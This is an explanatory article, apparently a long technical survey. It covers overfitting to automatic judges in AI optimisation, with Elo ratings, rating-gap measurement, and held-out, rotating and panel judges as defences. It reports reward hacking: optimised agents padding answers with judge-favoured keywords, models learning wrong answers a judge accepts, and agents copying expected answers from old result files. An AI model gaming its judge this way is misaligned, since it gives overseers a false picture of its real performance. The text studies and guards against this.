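# Held-out, rotating and combined judges as defences against overfitting to a judge

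## How an optimiser comes to fit its judge

Held-out judges, rotating judges and panels of judges are three defences against the same fault in automatic improvement of AI systems, where a system earns better ratings from its judge without getting better at its task. A judge is anything that picks the better of two outputs or scores a single one. Developers need one when no program can check the result. A program can test code by running it or check a sum against an answer key, but there is no such test for a travel plan or a contract review, and people are too slow to read the thousands of outputs that one run can produce. The judge is therefore usually a language model. An optimiser is any procedure that produces candidates and uses the judge's verdicts to move towards the ones that rate well.

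### Judges, verdicts and Elo ratings

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model. The developer prompts it with the task, the output and some criteria, and asks for a verdict. A reward model is more specialised. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs so that it gives each output a single score for how much a person would like it. People can also be judges, and the argument below applies to them too.

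A judge can compare two outputs or score one alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists drawbacks of both formats. The number of possible pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of candidates, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Missing small differences is a serious problem for an optimiser. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat answers both ways. Scoring each answer from 0 to 100 left 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. When scoring tied a pair but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and its pick was correct 78.5% of the time.

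With pairwise verdicts the optimiser still needs one number per candidate. The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, supplies it. Before a match between a and b, their ratings Ra and Rb give a's expected score, which is roughly its chance of winning:

Ea = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Afterwards a's rating moves by the difference between the result and the expectation:

new Ra = Ra + K(s − Ea)

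Here s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, two candidates rated 1000 each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. A candidate with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. It gains about 3 points if it wins and loses about 29 if it is beaten.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and each match moves points from one competitor to the other. The formula also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that language-model judges break this assumption, since one may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. A rating then depends partly on which opponents a competitor faced.

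### A tournament of prompts

*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes DEEVO, an optimiser built on this arithmetic. DEEVO improves prompts, the written instructions a language model gets with each task, by breeding them.

A DEEVO run starts with ten prompts, each rated 1000. DEEVO pairs them at random, draws a task for each pair and has the same language model answer it under both prompts. The model then debates the two answers for three rounds, and a final call to it picks the winner. DEEVO counts this as a match and updates both ratings by the Elo rule. Another call combines the two prompts into a new one, using the debate transcript to decide which passages of each parent to keep (crossover). With probability 0.4, the child is also edited, for example by adding an instruction or clarifying the wording (mutation). Children start at 1000. Because Elo needs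 many matches to rate a new prompt, DEEVO reserves a quota of places for children in the next generation and fills the rest with the highest-rated prompts. After five generations, it returns the highest-rated prompt.

This loop uses no answer key, but it can still find good prompts. On a customer-service benchmark with known right answers, DEEVO's winning prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the best rival method. On navigation puzzles, DEEVO and the same rival tied at about 97%.

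The ratings are weaker evidence. Nair and colleagues read their rise over the generations as improvement, but the surviving prompts' average would climb above 1000 even if every match were decided at random, because new prompts enter at 1000 and low-rated ones drop out. The highest correlation between a prompt's accuracy and its rating was 0.156. On open-ended writing tasks, a model's verdict was the only measure of success. DEEVO's outputs won 81.7% of those comparisons, and the paper names no separate judge model for them. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that models may develop their own criteria that drift from what a business wants.

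The weak point here is the judge rather than Elo. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick and Ash, 2026) also selects by Elo rating, but its matches compare how many database questions two programs answered correctly, so the loop can overfit its questions but has no judge to overfit. *AutoSG* (2026), which writes programs for costly optimisation problems, picks its final program by Elo rating in a tournament judged by a language model, without trying the candidates on any problem. Elo may also add little to the search. *PrefPO* (2026), which describes another prompt optimiser, reports no noticeable difference between choosing contestants by Elo and choosing them at random.

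### Best of K, and reinforcement learning

Many optimisers don't use a tournament. The simplest method is best of K, which samples K answers to one prompt, has the judge score them, and keeps the one with the highest score. (This K is the number of candidates and is unrelated to the K in the Elo rule.) The model doesn't change, and a larger K means a more intensive search.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The version that recurs in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that it was used to train DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, say eight, and the judge scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the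 average more probable and those below it less probable. If the judge gives six of the eight answers a 1 for acceptance and the other two a 0 for rejection, each accepted answer gets an adjusted score of +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. If all eight get the same score, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with dividing by the spread. As a model improves, its answers grow alike and their scores bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9. Dividing by that small spread then amplifies the judge's random noise into a full-sized training signal. The paper's remedy is a small tournament of pairwise verdicts within each group, with every pair judged in both orders to cancel any bonus for coming first.

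### Three parts of a score

Why any of these loops should drift towards the judge's mistakes becomes clear once the score comes apart. For one judge and one prompt, write the score of an output as

score = q + c + e

where q is the output's true quality, c is a constant offset and e is an error that depends on the output. The offset is the judge's general leniency or severity on that prompt, the same for every answer to it. The error is what the judge adds for, say, length or a confident tone, plus the luck of the draw when its verdict varies from one call to the next. To make the split unique, let e average zero over the starting model's answers to that prompt.

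Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels c and leaves the difference in q plus the difference in e. So c doesn't affect which answer wins in best of K, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preference probabilities and, in training that penalises distance from a reference model, the same best policy. An offset, such as a judge's harshness, matters only when scores meet a fixed pass mark or when a loop compares answers to different prompts.

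A judge can therefore agree well with a reference overall and still be bad at picking the best answer to a prompt. In Landesberg's main data, 5,000 prompts with four answers each, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts. That variance combines the offset with real differences in how well the models handled each prompt, and neither helps to pick an answer. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers but only at 0.27 within a prompt. Picking the answer it scored highest captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have made.

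The answer with the highest q + e wins, and selection cannot separate quality (q) from error (e). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The winner's lead then divides between them in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a constant that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) also uses. The winning answer therefore scores about 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With only four draws, each share is about 0.73, so more search increases both. When all the answers are equal in quality, the whole lead is error, and the winner is simply the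 answer with the largest error, as *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) points out.

This is the mild case, because quality still rises whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot explain their results. They optimised against small reward models and checked the results with a gold judge, a larger reward model that served as the ground truth. The gold score rose and then fell, so either the errors did not follow the distribution this case assumes, or something besides selection on noise contributed to the fall.

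A long run is worse than a single draw partly because some of the judge's error repeats. Arbuzov separates a judge's lasting preferences from noise that varies with every judgment. Noise may make the wrong candidate win once, but the candidate's descendants do not inherit that advantage. A lasting preference favours the same traits in every match, so GRPO makes those traits more probable and crossover copies them into the children.

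Wahi (2026) describes a clear case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on optimisers that rewrite prompts for contract and compliance review. One judge compared an agent's reasons for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's reasons, and it relied heavily on certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent surrounded every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords, though nothing in the edit history had directed the optimiser to them. The pass rate on reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding actual defects did not change. The compliance suites held fewer than twenty cases each, and the figures come from single runs. But re-running an unchanged suite usually moved the result by one case at most, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

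Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, foresaw this danger for their own system, which measures fitness only by a language model's verdicts. They have the judge check specific requirements instead of giving an overall mark. This leaves less room for e, though a judge can still be wrong about whether an output meets a requirement.

### Fitting the judge and fitting the test prompts

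Judge overfitting is the part of a gain in a training judge's ratings that comes from that judge's particular errors rather than from better output. A training judge is one whose verdicts reward or select the candidates. Over a fixed set of prompts, the gain equals the change in q plus the change in e. The change in e is the overfitting, so errors the judge made from the start do not count. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning against language-model judges, likewise measures the rise since step 0 in the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted.

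Overfitting to a judge is also called overoptimisation, judge hacking or reward hacking, though reward hacking is a broader term. In some of Wahi's early runs, for example, agents found old result files on disk and copied the expected answers from them, scoring 47 out of 47; without file access, the same agent scored 68.1%. A second judge would not have helped, since it would have passed the copied answers too.

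A system can also overfit its test prompts. Using more prompts, the usual precaution, fixes most of this but does not reduce overfitting to a judge. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions with known answers, so no judge was involved. The final score overstated accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

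Held-out questions do not remove a judge's errors, which recur on new questions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models with GRPO on school arithmetic problems, rewarding answers that a fixed language-model judge rated as correct. The same judge then assessed the models' answers to 200 unseen problems. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained under a judge with 3 billion, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that was correct went from 61% to 59%. With true correctness as the reward, the same training raised that model's accuracy on unseen problems by 5.4 points. The accepted mistakes look plausible. For example, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted an answer that correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

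Testing a system on new prompts with the same judge can reveal whether it has fitted its prompts. Detecting whether it has fitted its judge requires a different judge or a check that needs no judge. DEEVO's test on writing used new tasks, which doesn't rule out fitting to the judge.

### The three defences

The error e is specific to one judge, and a different judge makes at least partly different errors. All three defences work only to the extent that the judges' errors differ.

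A held-out judge is one whose verdicts never reach the optimiser. If the training judge's ratings rise and the held-out judge's do not, that is a sign of overfitting. Rotation means using one judge at a time and changing the judge by match, batch or period, so that an output that benefits from one judge's errors loses that advantage when the judge changes. A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same output into one, which reduces the effect of errors that only one member makes but not of errors that all the members make.

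## Measuring the gap between training and held-out ratings

A held-out judge provides a second opinion on a run, but comparing two judges takes some care. Judges differ in strictness and in how sharply they separate good work from bad, and either difference can look like overfitting. The rating gap allows for the first by counting only gains since the start of the run. If T is the training judge's rating and H the held-out judge's, then

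rating gap = (T_end − T_start) − (H_end − H_start)

### The procedure

1. Save a checkpoint before any optimisation and more at regular intervals. For a prompt optimiser, a checkpoint can be the best prompt so far.
2. Choose a fixed set of old outputs as frozen opponents, on prompts that the optimiser never sees. Have every checkpoint answer those prompts, and store the answers.
3. Show both judges the same pairs, each with one checkpoint answer and one opponent answer, in both orders.
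4. Compute a separate rating for each judge.
5. Subtract each judge's rating of the starting checkpoint, so that both curves begin at zero.
6. Plot both curves against optimisation pressure.

The idea predates the use of general-purpose language models as judges. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. One model then supplied the reward during training, while the other only scored the results. As a slower check, paid workers compared snapshots of the system, and their comparisons were used to calculate Elo ratings relative to the initial snapshot.

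The training judge and the held-out judge must grade the same stored answers. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading against lists of criteria, reports a gain from training of 0.039 under the training judge and 0.023 under a second judge. But the second judge graded newly generated answers, so, as the paper acknowledges, the difference could come from the change of judge or from random variation between the two sets of answers.

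The order of the answers matters because some judges favour a position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge, 24% to 53% of the pairs got contradictory verdicts because the judge chose the same position both times. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found less bias, with judges' choices between 0.2 and 19 percentage points away from an even split between positions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in the 2026 language models it covers. Averaging the two orders removes position bias of any size but doubles the number of calls.

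Storing the answers also lets both judges rate all the checkpoints together after the run. Otherwise, an update to a judge can look like a change in the system. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score student essays and compared five older models with their successors. Scores shifted with all five version changes, by up to 133 points on a 1000-point scale. If the ratings have to be plotted during the run, rescoring a small fixed set of outputs each time can help detect changes in a judge. In Sunkavalli's study, a set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

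The horizontal axis can show the number of candidates tried for a prompt optimiser, and either training steps or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model for reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved. For best of K, it is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, or about 1.8 for K = 16. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against KL divergence, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still measure effort this way in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning has a far larger KL divergence than best of K for the same change in score, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisers. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold judge's score against the training judge's.

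### Why the opponents are frozen

Ratings from matches between candidates, like DEEVO's, cannot show whether the whole population is improving. Matches only move points between members, so ten prompts that start at 1000 still average 1000 however many they play. If all ten learn to produce a confident opening summary that the judge likes, the trick gives none of them an advantage over the others. Their ratings don't change, even though each would easily beat its ancestor. A real improvement shared by all ten wouldn't change the ratings either. A held-out judge doesn't help, because its ratings of the same ten prompts also average 1000.

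Ratings drift when members come and go, but the drift is hard to interpret. This problem appeared early in work on programs that learn games by playing themselves. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) reports ratings based only on the matches in which new networks qualified for promotion. It notes that this biases the ratings upwards, because a network that qualifies by luck keeps the extra points and the next network's rating builds on them. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) treats a final tournament between all the finished models as more informative than the ratings from training.

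Frozen opponents give the ratings a fixed reference point, so a checkpoint that beats them more often gains points without lowering any other checkpoint's rating. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark for the game StarCraft II, rates its reference agents in advance and sets one of them at 1000. It then finds the rating that best fits a new agent's results, keeping the reference ratings fixed. With two judges, the opponents should be rated separately under each, using that judge's verdicts on matches between the opponents, because the judges may disagree about which opponent is best.

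Fitting a rating this way also avoids a weakness of updating after every match. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, point out that such ratings depend on the order of the matches. For a single opponent, or a pool of equals, the fit is simply the Elo formula turned round. With the opponents at 0 and a win rate of p,

R = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for example, a checkpoint scored 31% against a chess engine rated 2,470. That score put the checkpoint 139 points below the engine, at 2,331.

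Opponents of middling strength are the most useful. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 language models in turn as the sole opponent on a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. The ranking from matches against o3 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairings, while a mid-strength opponent, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.96. Several opponents are safer than one, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings were highly sensitive to the choice of a single baseline. It also helps if some opponents come from outside the run. For example, *Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolves programs for the game Core War against their own past champions and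 tests them against programs that people designed.

As a run improves, a checkpoint may win every match, which makes its rating infinite. *AlphaStar Unplugged* deals with this by adding more reference agents. Any new opponents must also play against the stored answers of earlier checkpoints, including the first, or the zero point of the rating scale will shift.

### A worked example

Suppose the frozen opponents are all rated 0 and each reading uses 500 matches. In each match, a judge compares one pair of answers in both orders.

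| Judge | Win rate at start | Rating at start | Win rate at end | Rating at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 52% | +14 | 80% | +241 | 227 |
| Held-out | 47% | −21 | 60% | +70 | 91 |

The gain is 227 Elo points under the training judge and 91 under the held-out judge, a gap of 136 points, so about 40% of the gain transfers. Measured by win rate, the gain is 28 percentage points under the training judge and 13 under the held-out judge, so 46% transfers. The two shares differ because Elo stretches differences in win rate towards the ends of the scale.

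To find the margin of error, start with a single win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error over n matches as √(p(1 − p)/n). Near a win rate of p, a small change in the win rate changes the rating by 174/(p(1 − p)) times as much, where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of R = 174 / √(n × p(1 − p))

The standard error for the training judge is 15.6 points at the start and 19.4 at the end, and for the held-out judge it is 15.6 and 15.9. If the four readings are independent, their variances add, and the gap has a standard error of √(15.6² + 19.4² + 15.6² + 15.9²), or about 33 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 65 points, so the true gap probably lies between 70 and 200 points. The 40% is just as rough, with a margin of about 21 percentage points either way. Imprecision is another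 reason to avoid weak opponents, since a single reading at a 95% win rate would have a standard error of 36 points.

The four readings aren't really independent, and that usually helps. If the 500 prompts happen to suit the final checkpoint, both judges' win rates go up together, and the subtraction removes the shared luck. In general,

Var(T − H) = Var(T) + Var(H) − 2 Cov(T, H)

If the two judges' verdicts on each checkpoint's answers have a correlation of 0.5, and the checkpoints still count as independent, the margin falls from 65 points to about 46. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces it further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule because it requires no extra resources. But in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), which measures how image distortions change models' accuracy, pairing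 cut the variance to about a third in some conditions and barely reduced it in others. Pairing reduces the variance little when one judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict, because the two judges' verdicts then have little variation in common.

Some dependence widens the margin of error instead. If each prompt supplies five matches against five opponents, those matches tend to be won or lost together. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. The simplest way to handle both kinds of dependence is to resample whole prompts many times, recompute all four ratings each time and see how much the gap varies. The resulting margin still covers only a single run, and another run with a different random seed might have a different gap.

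### Why change over time means more than a single reading

In the example, the training judge was already slightly more lenient towards the system before any optimisation. With direct scoring, such differences can be much larger. Sunkavalli's judges differed in strictness by up to 219 points out of 1000, although their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. In *K-Bench* (2026), which grades AI agents on scientists' requests, three judges ranked nine models almost identically, but the strictest gave an average mark of 5.37 and the most lenient 6.38. Pairwise comparison cancels out a judge's overall strictness, but not its bias towards the opponents' style.

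A gap measured only at the end of a run combines these starting differences with the effect of overfitting, and the two can even have opposite signs. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), a judge rewarded a model for varied approaches to mathematics problems. Compared with the training judge, the held-out judge rated the model as more varied before training and less varied afterwards.

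Subtracting each judge's starting ratings removes any constant difference between the judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) grade the same answers with a training judge and a stronger gold judge every 20 steps. They look only at whether the two rating curves diverge, not at the size of the gap, because a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down without changing its shape.

The subtraction doesn't remove a difference in sensitivity, though. Suppose the held-out judge agrees with the training judge whenever it reaches a consistent verdict, but on half the pairs it picks the first answer in both orders. Each of those pairs counts as half a win. If the final checkpoint wins 80% of the other pairs, its overall win rate is 65% and its rating is 108, compared with 241 under the training judge. If the win rate started at 50% under both judges, the gap has grown by 133 points without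 any overfitting, almost the same as in the worked example.

One way to detect this is to compare how far apart each judge rates the frozen opponents. If the held-out judge's ratings are spread half as widely as the training judge's, they will probably show only about half of any real gain. Gao and colleagues dealt with both problems in their reward models by shifting each model's scores so that the starting system averaged zero, then rescaling the training judges' scores using separate comparisons.

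The shape of the held-out curve also helps distinguish overfitting from low sensitivity in the held-out judge. An insensitive judge's ratings still rise when quality rises, only more slowly. Low sensitivity therefore cannot explain a held-out curve that falls while the training curve climbs. A widening gap between two rising curves is much weaker evidence of overfitting, because low sensitivity could also cause it.

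### When the held-out judge's errors change

All this assumes that the held-out judge makes the same kinds of error throughout the run. But the optimiser changes the outputs, and a judge may be less accurate on the new ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out the effect:

judged change = J × true change + δ

Here J is the share of good outputs that the judge passes minus the share of bad outputs that it passes, both measured on the old version. The second term, δ, is the change in the share of good outputs passed times p, plus the change in the share of bad outputs passed times 1 − p, where p is the proportion of the new version's outputs that are good. If the judge's error rates stay the same, δ is zero, and a judge that is better than chance gets the direction of the change right but understates its size.

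*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a real improvement lowers the judge's pass rate. The judge passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, so J is 0.85. A new version raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, but its good outputs are slightly harder to recognise, so the judge passes only 87% of them. Then δ is −0.03 × 0.65, or −1.95 percentage points, and the judged change is 0.85 × 2 − 1.95 = −0.25 points.

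Li tested how common such shifts are on public coding agents, whose patches a program can check by running tests. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of versions, and 32 of the 60 comparisons had a detectable error of this kind. In a separate test on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward ignores.

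Divergence between training and held-out ratings doesn't by itself prove overfitting. If the held-out judge gives lower ratings to a harmless new layout, the gap overstates overfitting. If it rewards the same trick as the training judge, the gap understates overfitting, and the two curves may never separate. Checking the judge on an old labelled set won't reveal either problem because, as Li notes, fixed outputs show only that the judge itself is stable. Correcting the judge's verdicts with error rates from the previous version can make comparisons less accurate. In the coding data, this correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

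The better remedy is to check a sample of current outputs against ground truth. Where there is no ground truth, someone has to read the outputs on which the judges disagree. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that divergence could also come from a gold judge whose errors change with the system. They therefore also looked at the disputed criteria and at how the outputs had changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

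### Other measures of the gap

Many studies use judges that score outputs one at a time, so they report something other than an Elo gap, most simply the difference between the two judges' mean scores on the same answers. This difference depends partly on how strict each judge is, so only its change since the start of training is informative. Even that change is distorted if one judge's scores respond more strongly than the other's to real improvement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. Its pass rate is 30% when every answer is bad and 90% when every answer is good, so it rises by only six-tenths of any real gain in the share of good answers. The difference can also level off simply because the training judge's scores are close to their maximum.

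Mean scores also hide disagreements that cancel out. If each judge credits 10% of criteria that the other refuses, their means are equal. When judges mark separate criteria, it is therefore better to count the share that the training judge credits and the held-out judge refuses, which Yang and colleagues call overclaim. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, narrow this to what the system has just learned. They take the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit 25 training steps earlier:

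exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges refuse / weight of all newly credited criteria

An error-prone training judge has a high exploitation rate from the beginning, so they plot the rate's change since the first reading. The rate can also mislead because a criterion that the training judge credits by random error looks like a new success, which makes such errors overrepresented among newly credited criteria. Late in a run, there may be so few new credits that a handful can move the rate. Any measure that relies on criteria also misses faults that the criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original.

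For tasks with an answer key, the share of known-wrong answers that the training judge accepts needs no second judge. Wang fixes the pass mark at the start, where the judge accepts 80% of correct answers, and then follows the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers above that mark. To compare judges that start from different rates, he computes

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

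A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later has a fooled fraction of 0.5. This measure misleads when the answer key or the program that reads the answers is wrong. A check of 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong found that the program had misread 5.7% of them. The measure can also rise while a system improves. If the judge accepts 10 of 40 wrong answers at first and 5 of 10 later, the rate doubles although the number of accepted wrong answers has halved. Counting accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers avoids this problem.

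The last common measure is the rank correlation between the two judges' ratings of the checkpoints. Kendall's tau, for example, is the share of checkpoint pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is unaffected by how strict each judge is, but also by the size of the gains. If both judges in the worked example rated every checkpoint above the one before, tau would be 1, even though 60% of the gain failed to transfer. It would fall only once the held-out judge started to prefer earlier checkpoints. Tau can also be misleadingly low when checkpoints are nearly equal, because chance then decides their order.

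Rankings can also be stable when the verdicts behind them are poor. Feuer and colleagues examined a benchmark that turns judges' verdicts into Elo-style ratings. The rankings were almost perfectly stable, but the judges' own marks on the benchmark's criteria left, on average, about 55% of the variance in their overall verdicts unexplained. In Li's coding data, rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.79, yet in eight comparisons the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that running the tests could not establish.

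## How large the gap has been

The first measurements used reward models for both judges. The split-half experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covered language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The training judge and the held-out judge agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training judge gave higher scores on average. Larger reward models were more robust to overfitting. When each language model trained against a reward model of its own size, the small language models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter judge. The held-out judge was similar to the training judge because both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, and the paper warns that the two may fail together.

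Later that year, Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the gold score. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the choices of a 6-billion-parameter gold judge, then optimised a language model against each. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is

best of K: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

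where α sets the early climb, β sets the later loss, and both have separate values for each method and training judge. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula after seeing results up to K = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to K = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the training judge's own score, so the curves describe the gold score and not the gap. The check was again another judge, which counts as the truth only because its choices had labelled the training data.

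### Medical and science questions

Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with general-purpose language models as judges. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria, averaging about 30 for medicine and 27 for science. GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share met.

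Every 20 steps, the model in training answered questions from two other benchmarks: 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard, whose rubrics physicians wrote, and a set from ResearchQA, including 368 that never appeared in training. GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so it was too expensive to use on every training answer. It is a stronger judge from another developer, but its grades are not ground truth.

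On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising, to 72%. The difference between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Much of that difference arises because GPT-4o-mini grades more leniently, so the 15-point increase is a better measure of the rating gap than the full 44 points.

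The gold score fell further in the science run, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. At that stage GPT-4o-mini credited 89.5% of the criteria and Claude credited 46.0%. Only 0.1% of the criteria were credited by Claude alone, whereas random disagreement would have produced errors in both directions. The late science answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit, which may by itself have lowered the scores somewhat.

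Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which changes the criteria but keeps the same judge. At each training step, it randomly removes 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. An opening summary added only to satisfy "well organised" earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing. Dropout needs no extra calls because GPT-4o-mini already grades the whole rubric in one call.

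The table gives the average difference between the two judges' scores over steps 400 to 600, in percentage points.

| Task | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Medicine | 4B | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Science | 8B | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Science | 4B | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Science | 1.7B | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

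Dropout narrowed the difference in every case except the smallest model on medicine. The best result was for the 8-billion-parameter model on science, where 50% dropout also raised the average gold score over those steps from 50.4% to 57.4%. The gains were largest on criteria that required analysis, such as comparing findings or stating limitations, and smaller on those that required examples.

Dropout slowed the decline, but the gold score in the same science run still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so stopping the ordinary run near step 200, when its gold score was about 67%, would have given a higher score than training with dropout to step 600.

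The medical improvements are small enough to be due to chance. Most settings had a single run, but the 4-billion-parameter model had two medical runs with 50% dropout. One averaged a gold score of 26.2%, three points above the 23.2% average without dropout, and the other averaged 23.1%.

This also weakens the case for block dropout, a variant that removes similarly worded criteria together so that a near-copy cannot keep rewarding the same trick. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of task and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points of gold score. That consistency is some evidence in its favour, but the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of those two medical runs.

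### School arithmetic with known answers

Claude's marks are still opinions, whereas Wang's study uses an answer key to check results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It covers 12 model-judge pairs, with two to four runs each. The models have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The eight judges come from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The reward was based on the probability the judge gave "Yes" relative to "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. Every five or ten steps, the model answered the unseen problems greedily, always choosing its most probable next token, so that random sampling didn't affect its answers.

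Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs. By step 150, average accuracy was below its starting value in ten pairs, though by only 2 or 3 points in two of them, and unchanged in the two pairs with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge.

The next table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with the judges in order of their AUC before training. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the change in acceptance minus the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

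| Judge | AUC | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% | 42 |
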